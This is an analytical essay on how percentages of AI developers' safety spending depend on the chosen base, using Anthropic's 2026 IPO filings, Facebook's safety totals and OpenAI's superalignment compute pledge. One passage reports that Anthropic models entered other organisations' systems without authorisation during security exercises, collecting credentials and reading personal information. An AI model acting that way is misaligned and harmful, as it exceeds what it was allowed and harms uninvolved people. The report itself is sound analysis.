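# Choosing the denominator when measuring what AI developers spend on safety

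## What a safety ratio is and how one outlay gives many percentages

Companies that build advanced AI systems put some of their money, computing power and staff time into keeping those systems from doing harm. The companies and their critics argue about whether this is enough, and they tend to cite safety ratios, which express safety resources as a percentage of revenue, computing power, research spending, staff or company value. The numerator is the outlay, meaning the resources a developer puts into safety in a stated period. The denominator, or base, can be almost any measure of the developer's size.

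Safety work is work whose main purpose is to prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment research (getting systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse. Capabilities work makes AI systems more capable. A lot of work does both, and people disagree about how to classify it. The usual convention is to count it as capabilities work unless a source classifies it differently.

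Suppose a developer spends $300 million on safety over six months. We can compare this invented sum with real figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. For the six months to 30 June, it reported revenue of $16,286 million and compute and infrastructure costs of $8,945 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The rounded amounts in TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* agree. In May, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering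 costs*.

The same $300 million is 1.8% of revenue, 3.4% of compute and infrastructure costs, or 0.03% of the May valuation. All three percentages are correct, but a press officer would probably cite the 3.4% and a hostile columnist the 0.03%.

Research and development is another natural base. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that this expense grew about fivefold in a year without giving the amount, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Of the $8.95 billion compute bill, serving paying customers took at most $2.38 billion and free access to Claude at most an estimated $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Research and development also includes pay, so the full expense is higher than its compute alone. Tom's Hardware also calculates that Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue, about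 $10.7 billion, after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, so everything else it spent, including research and development, came to roughly $11.4 billion. The research and development expense is therefore between $5.9 billion and $11.4 billion, and the invented outlay is between 2.6% and 5.1% of it.

Financial Express' figures provide three more denominators: the operating loss, the operating costs (revenue plus that loss), and the cash and short-term investments held at the end of June.

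| Base, Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | $300 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | $0.693 billion | 43% |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion | at most 5.1% |
| Compute and infrastructure costs | $8.945 billion | 3.4% |
| Research and development expense | $5.9–11.4 billion | 2.6–5.1% |
| Revenue | $16.286 billion | 1.8% |
| Operating costs | $16.979 billion | 1.8% |
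| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $131.65 billion | 0.23% |
| Valuation, May | $965 billion | 0.03% |

The largest of these percentages is nearly 1,400 times the smallest. The operating loss is an unsuitable denominator because the ratio would rise sharply as the loss shrank and become meaningless once the company turned a profit. Each of the other denominators is plausible.

### Matching the top to the bottom

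Some of the spread comes from mixing two types of quantity. Revenue and costs are flows, measured over a period, while valuations, bank balances and headcounts are stocks, measured at a moment. Dividing a flow by a stock is legitimate, but the result depends on the length of the period. If a developer spends $300 million on safety over six months, the ratio to a $965 billion valuation is 0.03%. If it spends at the same rate for a year, the ratio is 0.06%. Dividing by revenue avoids this problem because a longer period brings in more revenue as well as more outlay.

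Market value also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic set its share price at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The next day its market value reached about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The same invented outlay therefore fell from 0.020% of market value to 0.015% overnight.

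Even when both figures are flows, they have to cover the same period. A mismatch can be very hard to spot in a company growing this fast. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, slightly more than its revenue for the whole first half. Dividing a six-month safety outlay of $300 million by that quarter's revenue gives 1.8%, the same to one decimal place as the correct ratio for the first half. But if the developer kept spending at that rate, it spent only $150 million in the quarter, and the matched ratio is 0.9%.

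Annualised figures can lead to the same mistake. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's revenue at about $46 billion a year, based on the second quarter's pace. Six months of outlay is 0.7% of that, but the fair comparison is with a full year of outlay at the same rate, which is 1.3%.

The numerator and denominator also have to match in scope, because a ratio is strictly a share only if the numerator is part of the denominator. Suppose the $300 million breaks down into $180 million of compute, $90 million of pay and $30 million for outside testers and contractors. The earlier figure of 3.4% of compute and infrastructure costs then comes from dividing a sum that includes salaries by a bill that mostly doesn't. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists Anthropic's computing costs as fees to cloud providers, data-centre facilities and rental, equipment leases and energy. The like-for-like share is $180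 million over $8,945 million, or 2.0%. The 3.4% is still a valid ratio of total safety spending to the compute bill, but a reader who sees "3.4% of compute" will almost certainly mistake it for the share of compute that went to safety.

"Share of compute" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to total compute or research compute. Total compute is all the computing power a developer uses in a period, including for customers, research, monitoring and idle reserve. Research compute is the part used for research and development, including training runs. The same $180 million is 2.0% of Anthropic's total compute costs and at most 3.0% of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use. Even that base is a little too wide for research compute, because "internal use" includes employees running Claude for ordinary office work.

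All of these ratios are averages over everything the developer spent. Marginal quantities, which concern the next unit, can be quite different. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss partly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which, in the words Rijo quotes, "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's whole compute and infrastructure spending for that quarter at nearly $10 billion, so about half of it went on this more expensive compute. If the safety researchers had asked for more chip time in August and the company had bought it, the price would presumably have been the short-term one. An average over the whole bill understates what that request would have cost.

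The distinction matters at least as much for results. A ratio of 1.8% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the developer's next million dollars of safety spending would uncover a serious fault or whether its last fifty million uncovered nothing.

### Kinds of safety cost

So far the outlay has been a single number. In practice it is a bundle of quite different costs, and accountants treat them differently.

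The most familiar kind of safety spending is research, which includes pay for the people who study alignment or interpretability and the compute their experiments use. Testing overlaps with research. Before a release, staff and outside evaluators probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer systems. Safeguards on deployed models are a separate category because their cost grows with the number of customers. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content and uses some compute every time it runs. Security spending protects the developer's own systems, above all the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy.

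All four reduce the profit in a company's accounts, but they are hard to find there because accounts of this sort group costs by business function, and safety isn't one of the functions. Tom's Hardware describes three main groups at Anthropic: cost of revenue (running Claude for paying customers), research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety researchers and their experiments would come under research and development, along with the people training the next model, while a classifier that screens customers' requests would presumably come under cost of revenue. Security could appear almost anywhere. Compute is no easier to separate, since Anthropic runs it as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the prospectus as quoted by Tom's Hardware, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

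If a safety total that includes classifiers is divided by research and development expense, part of the numerator comes from a different line of the accounts than the denominator. But leaving the classifiers out makes a developer that spends heavily on protecting its deployed products look careless.

Income that a developer gives up never appears in its accounts as a cost. Accountants record what a company earned and spent, not what it would have earned if it had released a model sooner. Anthropic's public prospectus contains several examples, which The Indian Express highlighted in October. The company delayed the initial training of a new advanced model by more than a month to improve its protections against theft. It also suspended certain cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training exercises after its models had got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The accounts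 include the salaries of the engineers who strengthened the defences, but not any income lost because of the delay.

Anthropic's figures allow an estimate of one item of this kind. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* puts nine-month revenue at $33,242 million, so that share is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The invented developer would have spent $450 million on safety over nine months. Had Anthropic refused all of those customers from the start, it would have given up around four or five times that amount in revenue, before subtracting what it saved by not serving them. A ratio that counts only spending would leave out this lost revenue. Some of the violations were presumably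 commercial and had little to do with harm, so it would be wrong to count the whole amount as a safety cost. Anthropic also hasn't given up this revenue, because it keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, and it expects their share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves.

The outlay leaves out opportunity cost, which is the value of a resource's best other use and may be more than its price. A developer short of chips that gives some of them to safety research loses whatever those chips would otherwise have produced. The developer may also gain, since customers may pay more for a model they trust and some safety work makes a product more reliable. Net cost is the outlay plus the lost opportunities, minus whatever the safety work earns the developer in sales, reliability or reputation. It could be much larger or smaller than the outlay, and in principle it could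 be negative.

A cost can appear in a developer's accounts and serve the public without being safety work. Rijo reports a $2.0 billion non-cash charge in Anthropic's third quarter for its programme of matching donations. Over nine months the programme cost $2.1 billion, about 6% of operating expenses according to CNN Chile. This figure is much easier to find in the accounts than a safety budget, and using it as the numerator would make the safety ratio look high. But it measures donations, which a developer could double without running any more tests on its models.

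### The missing numerator

Everything above rests on an invented figure of $300 million because the real one is missing. Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, according to a September article in The Indian Express that drew largely on Reuters' review of the document. The company did tell prospective investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

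The public version still doesn't seem to give a figure for safety spending. The Indian Express, Tom's Hardware and CNN Chile between them covered revenue, compute, customers, purchase commitments, donations and the safety incidents in the October filing and the November amendment, but none of them reports one. This is good evidence but not proof, because the October document ran to 335 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and several reporters could have missed a number in a footnote. However, a safety budget from a company that presents itself as safety-first would have been news.

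Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's public prospectus closely in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the company was downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Readers usually suspect developers of inflating their safety figures, since developers have a motive to make their safety effort look large to the public. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer also has some motive to make that effort look cheap in a prospectus, which is addressed to people who are about to buy its shares.

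Anthropic has published safety ratios but not the amount it spends. The Indian Express reports that, in a September blog post, the company said safety received 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research and development. Changing the base doubled the percentage, even within one week at one company. Applying the 6% to the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use gives about $356 million for the half-year, which suggests that the invented figure of $300 million is reasonable. But this estimate could easily be wrong, because it assumes that one week in July was typical of the six months before it, that a share of computing power equals a share of cost, and that Tom's Hardware's category matches Anthropic's. It also leaves out pay, classifiers on customers'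 traffic, and every kind of lost income.

### Two questions behind one percentage

People use safety ratios to answer two questions, often without noticing that there are two. The first is how much the developer gave up for safety, which matters to someone judging whether a company means what it says or would keep its commitments when they became expensive. The second is how much risk the safety work removed, which matters to a regulator deciding whether a model is fit for release and to anyone the model might harm.

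The answers can differ widely, as they did for Anthropic this year. Its models got into other organisations' systems during security exercises because, by the company's account in The Indian Express, a third-party testing environment allowed internet access despite instructions prohibiting it. Correcting such a setting costs almost nothing, and it would have prevented four models from entering real systems, in exercises that ran for between 10 and 34 hours, and one instance of collecting credentials and reading someone's personal information. The fix would round to zero on any of the bases in the table above. The month's delay to the new model may well have been one of the most expensive things Anthropic did for security all year, but nobody outside the company, and possibly nobody inside it, can tell whether it stopped a theft.

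## Share of revenue, profit or operating cost

Most people try revenue first as the denominator, largely because they can find the figure. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish its revenue, and auditors check the annual figure. The accounts used in a share offering also have to be recent. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic's June accounts would generally have become too old to use on 13 November, so the company needed its September results for any offering after that. Private companies do not have to publish their revenue. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats those figures as reported rather than filed.

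Revenue is also fairly hard to inflate, because customers have to pay it. A safety budget depends much more on which staff and chips the developer chooses to count. A company courting investors has a reason to exaggerate its revenue, but doing so would make its safety share look smaller. Revenue figures still call for some caution, because Anthropic's interim accounts are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and the cover of its prospectus carries a warning that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

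A bigger practical problem is that "revenue" can mean several things. Anthropic earned about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, according to thezvi. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Safety spending of $100 million a year would be about 0.3% of the first figure and 0.12% of the second.

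Measuring safety spending as a share of revenue follows the model of research intensity, which is a company's research and development spending divided by its sales. Economists and investors have used research intensity for decades to compare firms within an industry. Drugmakers typically spend well over a tenth of their sales on research, while oil producers spend less than a hundredth. The measure works because most of these firms are mature and pay for research out of what they sell, which AI developers often don't. Based on figures that Epoch AI compiled, spending on computing power for research alone equaled about 91% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. It equaled 268% of revenue at the Chinese developer MiniMax over the first nine months of 2025, and 678% at Z.ai, also Chinese, over the first six. Z.ai's figure is so high because the company had barely started selling anything.

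Legislators use revenue too. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets maximum fines as a share of worldwide annual turnover (revenue). The maximum is 7% or €35 million for prohibited uses of AI and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, whichever is higher. For small firms, the lower figure applies. Tying the maximum to revenue is meant to deter large companies as well as small ones, since a fixed fine that would ruin a start-up would be a minor expense for Google.

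The Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which makes a large difference for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The 3% ceiling on a fine issued in 2026 would be about $138 million, based on 2025 revenue. For a fine issued in 2027, revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the ceiling to nearly $1 billion.

### What fast growth does to the ratio

Suppose Anthropic had spent $100 million a year on safety since 2023. That figure is invented, but the revenue and operating losses are real and come from Financial Express for the periods to June 2026 and from Rijo for the third quarter. Operating costs are again revenue plus the operating loss.

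| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Safety outlay | Share of revenue | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $592 million | $100 million | 244% | 17% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3,366 million | $100 million | 26% | 3.0% |
| 2025 | $4,585 million | $12,645 million | $100 million | 2.2% | 0.79% |
| First half of 2026 | $16,286 million | $16,979 million | $50 million | 0.31% | 0.29% |
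| Third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | $17,523 million | $25 million | 0.15% | 0.14% |

Safety spending as a share of revenue falls from 26% in 2024 to 0.3% in the first half of 2026, even though the developer hasn't cut its safety budget. A critic could call this a collapse in commitment. A defender could reply that the 26% never showed unusual commitment, because in 2024 the company had hardly any revenue and investors were paying for almost everything.

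Keeping the share constant would have been just as awkward. If Anthropic had promised in 2024 to keep safety at 26% of revenue, it would have had to raise safety spending from $100 million that year to about $1.2 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it would have had to spend another $4.2 billion. On the estimates given earlier, that is at least 37%, and possibly as much as 71%, of its research and development expense for the half-year.

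It is hard to see how anyone could increase safety spending as fast as Anthropic's revenue has grown and still spend the money well. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, revenue over the preceding twelve months grew about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, while headcount grew about 2.7-fold. If safety spending had grown in line with headcount, its share of revenue would have fallen by almost four-fifths. Even compute and infrastructure expenses, which a company can increase faster than it can hire, grew only a little over fourfold in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025.

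There is still a case for tying some safety spending to sales. The number of Anthropic's customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the same twelve months. More customers mean more requests to screen and more accounts to investigate, so a developer that kept its misuse budget flat would check each customer less carefully. But the cost of finding out whether a new model deceives its testers is about the same for a thousand users as for a million. A revenue share therefore suits misuse work much better than deception testing, and a single percentage for both will be wrong for at least one of them.

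Revenue also changes with prices. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher for the same requests, and any safety spending would have been a correspondingly smaller share of it.

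Enforcement has a similar effect. According to Mint, the rule-breaking customers behind 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue probably included rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers. If the company had turned all of them away, a safety share of 2.0% of revenue would have risen to 2.1% or 2.2%. That increase is in the right direction but far too small to reflect the lost sales.

### Why profit fails

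Safety spending as a share of profit is a useless measure for a company near break-even, because the ratio can swing widely and change sign while the spending stays the same. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. Steady safety spending of $25 million a quarter would have been minus 1.5% of profit, then 2.6%, then minus 4.4%. Profit still seems to be a better measure than revenue of what a company can afford, since revenue already spent on chips and salaries isn't available for anything else.

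Companies often publish an adjusted profit, which leaves out certain costs and is usually more flattering. Anthropic's version excludes pay in shares and the donation charges, and came to $1,618 million for the first half of 2026, or 10% of revenue. For the third quarter, an early Bloomberg report, relayed by thezvi, put the margin at 11%. The amended prospectus then gave 15%, according to Nolan, and the nine-month total of $4,081 million in CNN Chile implies an adjusted profit of about $2.46 billion for the quarter. In the same three months, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, less than a quarter the size of the adjusted profit, and a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes had become more valuable. Anyone using profit as the base would first have to choose among these measures, which differ widely.

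Even when a company has healthy profits, the ratio of safety spending to profit is distorted, because safety spending reduces profit. Suppose a company would earn $1,000 million if it spent nothing on safety. If it spends $100 million, the ratio is 11%. If it spends $500 million, the ratio is 100%, so a fivefold increase in spending raises the ratio about ninefold. A failed advertising campaign or a fall in prices would also raise the ratio by lowering profit.

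### Operating cost as a steadier base

Operating cost is everything a company spends on running its business in a period, including the cost of serving customers but excluding interest and changes in the paper value of its financial instruments. It is an especially useful denominator for young companies because it includes spending funded by investors. In the table above, the constant outlay falls about tenfold as a share of operating cost between 2024 and the first half of 2026, and more than eightyfold as a share of revenue.

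If Anthropic had spent 1% of its operating costs on safety every year, safety spending as a share of revenue would have fallen from 8.7% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025 and 1.0% in the first half of 2026. This eightfold decline would not have reflected any change in the company's priorities.

The two Chinese developers show the same thing across companies. Over the periods that Epoch AI covers, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and expenses of $314 million, while Z.ai had revenue of $27 million and expenses of $312 million. If each had spent $10 million on safety, the outlay would have been 3.2% of expenses at both. As a share of revenue it would have been 19% at MiniMax and 37% at Z.ai, so Z.ai would have looked twice as committed because it sold half as much. (The two periods differ in length, but each ratio uses matching figures.)

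Choosing between revenue and cost as the denominator sometimes makes little difference. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so its costs were 2.6 times its revenue. Anthropic's costs were 2.8 times its revenue, so either denominator would have given much the same comparison between the two companies that year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's costs were only about 4% above its revenue, so its safety spending would be almost the same share of either.

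Large one-off items can distort operating cost. In 2025, Anthropic set aside $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. That was about 12% of the year's operating costs and had nothing to do with how the company divided its working budget. The $2.0 billion donation charge in the third quarter of 2026 made up 11% of that quarter's costs, so donating to charity made the company's commitment to safety look smaller.

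Operating cost is not always a steadier denominator than revenue. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its operating costs rose 66%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, partly because it bought expensive compute at short notice. Constant safety spending would have fallen by 32% as a share of revenue and by 40% as a share of operating costs. Higher compute prices would have lowered the share of operating costs regardless of how the company used the compute.

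Definitions of operating cost also vary more than definitions of revenue. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, using press reports of revenue and of losses before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The figure in the prospectus is $12.6 billion. The copyright settlement accounts for only about half of the difference. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, may explain part of the rest.

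Operating cost is a better denominator than revenue for a developer that is growing quickly or relies on investors' money, provided the comparison excludes one-off charges and covers at least a year. Revenue is adequate once it roughly covers the company's costs.

### Companies that sell other things

All of this assumes a company whose business is AI models. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, roughly three-quarters of it from advertising. Meta had about $165 billion, nearly all from advertising. A safety team costing $100 million a year would be 0.03% of Alphabet's revenue and 0.06% of Meta's. The same team would have been 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The percentages differ because search engines and social networks make a lot of money, so the difference is almost no evidence of how carefully each company develops its models.

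Safety spending could be divided by the revenue of the AI business alone, but companies don't necessarily report that figure. Large listed companies report results by segment, and the segments follow the way managers run the business. Alphabet has segments for Google's consumer services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures, and it puts much of the cost of developing general AI models in a separate group-level category with hardly any revenue. Meta has one segment for its apps and another for headsets and glasses. Even with full access to the books, an accountant would struggle to say how much of Google's advertising revenue is due to the AI model that now helps answer searches.

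A developer's safety share of revenue is also harder to interpret when it rents computers to other developers. SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, develops its own models and also sells computing services. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on those services, according to the Indian Express. Each payment increases SpaceXAI's revenue and lowers its safety share, even though Anthropic is using the computers. Microsoft is in a similar position because it received close to half of what OpenAI spent in 2025.

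Group revenue is still a reasonable base for the AI Act's turnover-based fines, even though it is a poor one for judging how a lab divides its effort. A fine has to hurt the company that pays it, and Google can pay from advertising income as easily as from any other source.

### Facebook's $13 billion

Facebook (now Meta) is a rare example of a large company that has published a total for its safety spending. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) reported that the company had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. According to Reuters' *Facebook spent over $13 billion on safety, security since 2016* (2021), the announcement came days after a newspaper reported that the company had failed to fix harms its own researchers had identified.

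Facebook didn't give the $13 billion as a share of anything, but the share can be calculated from its published accounts. Revenue from the start of 2017 to June 2021 was about $308 billion, so the share is 4.2%. That start date fits *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021), which counts from the US election of November 2016. Counting from January 2016 gives 3.9%. Over the shorter period, the $13 billion is about 10% of operating profit, which is a meaningful ratio here because Facebook was comfortably profitable throughout.

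Advertising revenue is a fair base here because most of the safety work was moderating content and removing influence operations on the platforms that earned that revenue. The 4% figure is a poor benchmark for an AI lab, whose safety work is of a different kind. It is also uncertain what the safety total should include, since Facebook said it had embedded safety teams in its product groups, and someone has to decide how much of those engineers' time counts as safety work.

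The $13 billion total sounds enormous partly because it covers nearly five years of spending, and a cumulative total can only rise. By the time of its 2023 responsibility report, Meta was claiming $20 billion since 2016, still with around 40,000 people, according to its *Preventing election interference*. The extra $7 billion was 3.9% of revenue over the added period if the new total ran to the end of 2022, or 2.9% if it ran to the middle of 2023. The total had grown by half, while the yearly share of revenue had stayed level or fallen.

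Facebook's safety and security workforce also quadrupled in five years, from 10,000 people in 2016 (Facebook, 2021) to 40,000 in 2021. The 40,000 included outside contractors who moderated content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. But annual revenue rose 3.8-fold over the same period, from $27.6 billion to about $105 billion. The workforce therefore grew only slightly faster than revenue, from roughly 360 workers per billion dollars of revenue in 2016 to 380 in 2021.

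In a recording of a 2019 staff meeting that leaked to The Verge, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told employees that Facebook's investment in safety was bigger than Twitter's whole revenue. He was arguing against breaking Facebook up, because a smaller company couldn't afford to spend as much. Twitter's revenue was about $3.0 billion in 2018 and $3.5 billion in 2019, so if he was right, Facebook was spending at least 4% to 5% of its 2019 revenue of $70.7 billion. That is consistent with the later figure of $13 billion.

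Zuckerberg compared Facebook's safety costs with Twitter's sales, and the comparison worked because Facebook was about twenty times Twitter's size. If Twitter had spent the same 5% of its revenue on safety, its budget would have been around $170 million, and Zuckerberg could have made the same claim. His point about what a large company can afford was reasonable. The 4% figure would have been less impressive, but more useful as evidence of how much Facebook was willing to give up for safety.

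## Share of total computing power

Unlike Facebook, which published a dollar total for safety and no percentage, AI developers tend to publish a share of their compute and no dollar total.

Compute is a natural denominator because it is usually an AI developer's largest cost. It made up 53% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026, based on the figures given earlier. OpenAI plans to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

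Computing power is also often the scarcest input. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company's two top priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute for even those two. At a conference in June 2026, he predicted that the whole world would not have enough compute to meet demand, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*. Brockman had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was defending a very expensive building programme. But OpenAI had already shut down its video generator to concentrate on fewer products, which suggests that the shortage was real.

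Most of a developer's total compute goes to training models, running research experiments and answering customers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that long-term, foundational research takes up the majority of the company's compute, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). He was rejecting a complaint that OpenAI had sidelined original research in favour of ChatGPT, so he may have overstated research's share. If he is right, any safety percentage at OpenAI would be less than twice as high when measured against research compute instead of total compute.

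Safety's share of total compute can fall as a developer gains customers, even if its share of research compute stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for research, including five for safety, and another 50 to serve customers. Safety research gets 3.3% of the total. If customer use grows to 300 units, that share drops to 1.25%, although safety still gets 5% of research compute.

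### The 20% pledge

The best-known safety ratio in the industry is a share of compute. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

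The words "to date" fixed the base at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips it bought later would not count. Many people dropped or blurred this condition almost immediately. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases. Leike himself left out the condition when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

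People also disagreed about who was supposed to get the compute. The announcement's opening paragraph introduced the team and the 20% in the same sentence, so most readers assumed the team would receive it. In a later passage, OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", described the team as its main bet in basic research, and said many other teams would contribute.

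OpenAI relied on the broader reading when US senators asked about the pledge in the summer of 2024. It replied that it was still keeping the commitment, which was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The reply was half right, because the announcement allowed for other teams but limited the compute to superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. In the letter, OpenAI referred to AI safety in general. Under that definition, a filter that stops ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers could count towards the 20%, which makes the pledge much easier to meet.

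### How growth dilutes a fixed amount

A fixed amount of compute quickly becomes a small share of the total at a company that keeps buying chips. Let K be the compute that OpenAI could use per year with what it had secured by July 2023. If its yearly compute started at K and then tripled each year, it would use K + 3K + 9K + 27K = 40K over four years.

The tripling is an assumption based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. Compute may have grown faster than spending, because newer chips generally do more work per dollar. The growth also won't have been the same every year.

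OpenAI could have meant several things by 20% of K. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The table shows each possibility as a share of OpenAI's growing total. The last row shows what a reader would have expected after hearing only "20% of OpenAI's compute".

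| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2K every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.2K in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.2K in all, mostly in year 4 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% of all compute, including new purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The first reading is probably the most natural. Chips are a stock that provides a flow of compute, so a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a project for four years provides 0.2K of compute each year, or 0.8K in total. This is a tenth of the 8K in the last row. If OpenAI meant 0.2K over the whole four years, the popular version of the pledge was forty times too large.

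These results depend on the growth rate, but the share would be well below 20% even if OpenAI's compute had only doubled each year. The four-year total would then be 15K, and the pledge would be 5.3% of it on the first reading or 1.3% on the second. If compute had quadrupled each year, the total would be 85K, and the pledge would be 0.9% or 0.2% of it.

A promise of 20% of all compute would have avoided the dilution, but it would have been extremely hard to keep. In the fourth year, alignment would have needed 5.4K, more than five times what the entire company used in the first year. As with the revenue share, probably no one could have expanded the research that fast and still used the chips well. OpenAI could instead have announced the fixed amount in chips or dollars, which would have been clearer but much less impressive after a year or two.

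### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, after Sutskever and Leike both resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They also said that OpenAI managers set compute budgets each quarter, and that researchers who need more during the quarter can request extra, known as "flex" compute. The team's regular budget was far below what it had expected, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. After resigning, Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

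Two years later, in an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*). A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The team's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

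Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the two articles may share some of them, so the articles shouldn't count as fully independent. But they agree with each other and with what Leike said under his own name. It seems very likely that the team got far less computing power than it expected.

Whether OpenAI broke the pledge is less clear, because it depends on how the pledge is read. On the first reading, the 1–2% provided in the first year was between a twentieth and a tenth of what OpenAI owed. If OpenAI had promised 0.2K in all, spread evenly, it provided between a fifth and two-fifths of the first year's share. If it had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it was on schedule. Murati's reported remark makes this last reading hard to believe, since nobody with such a plan would have called the commitment unrealistic.

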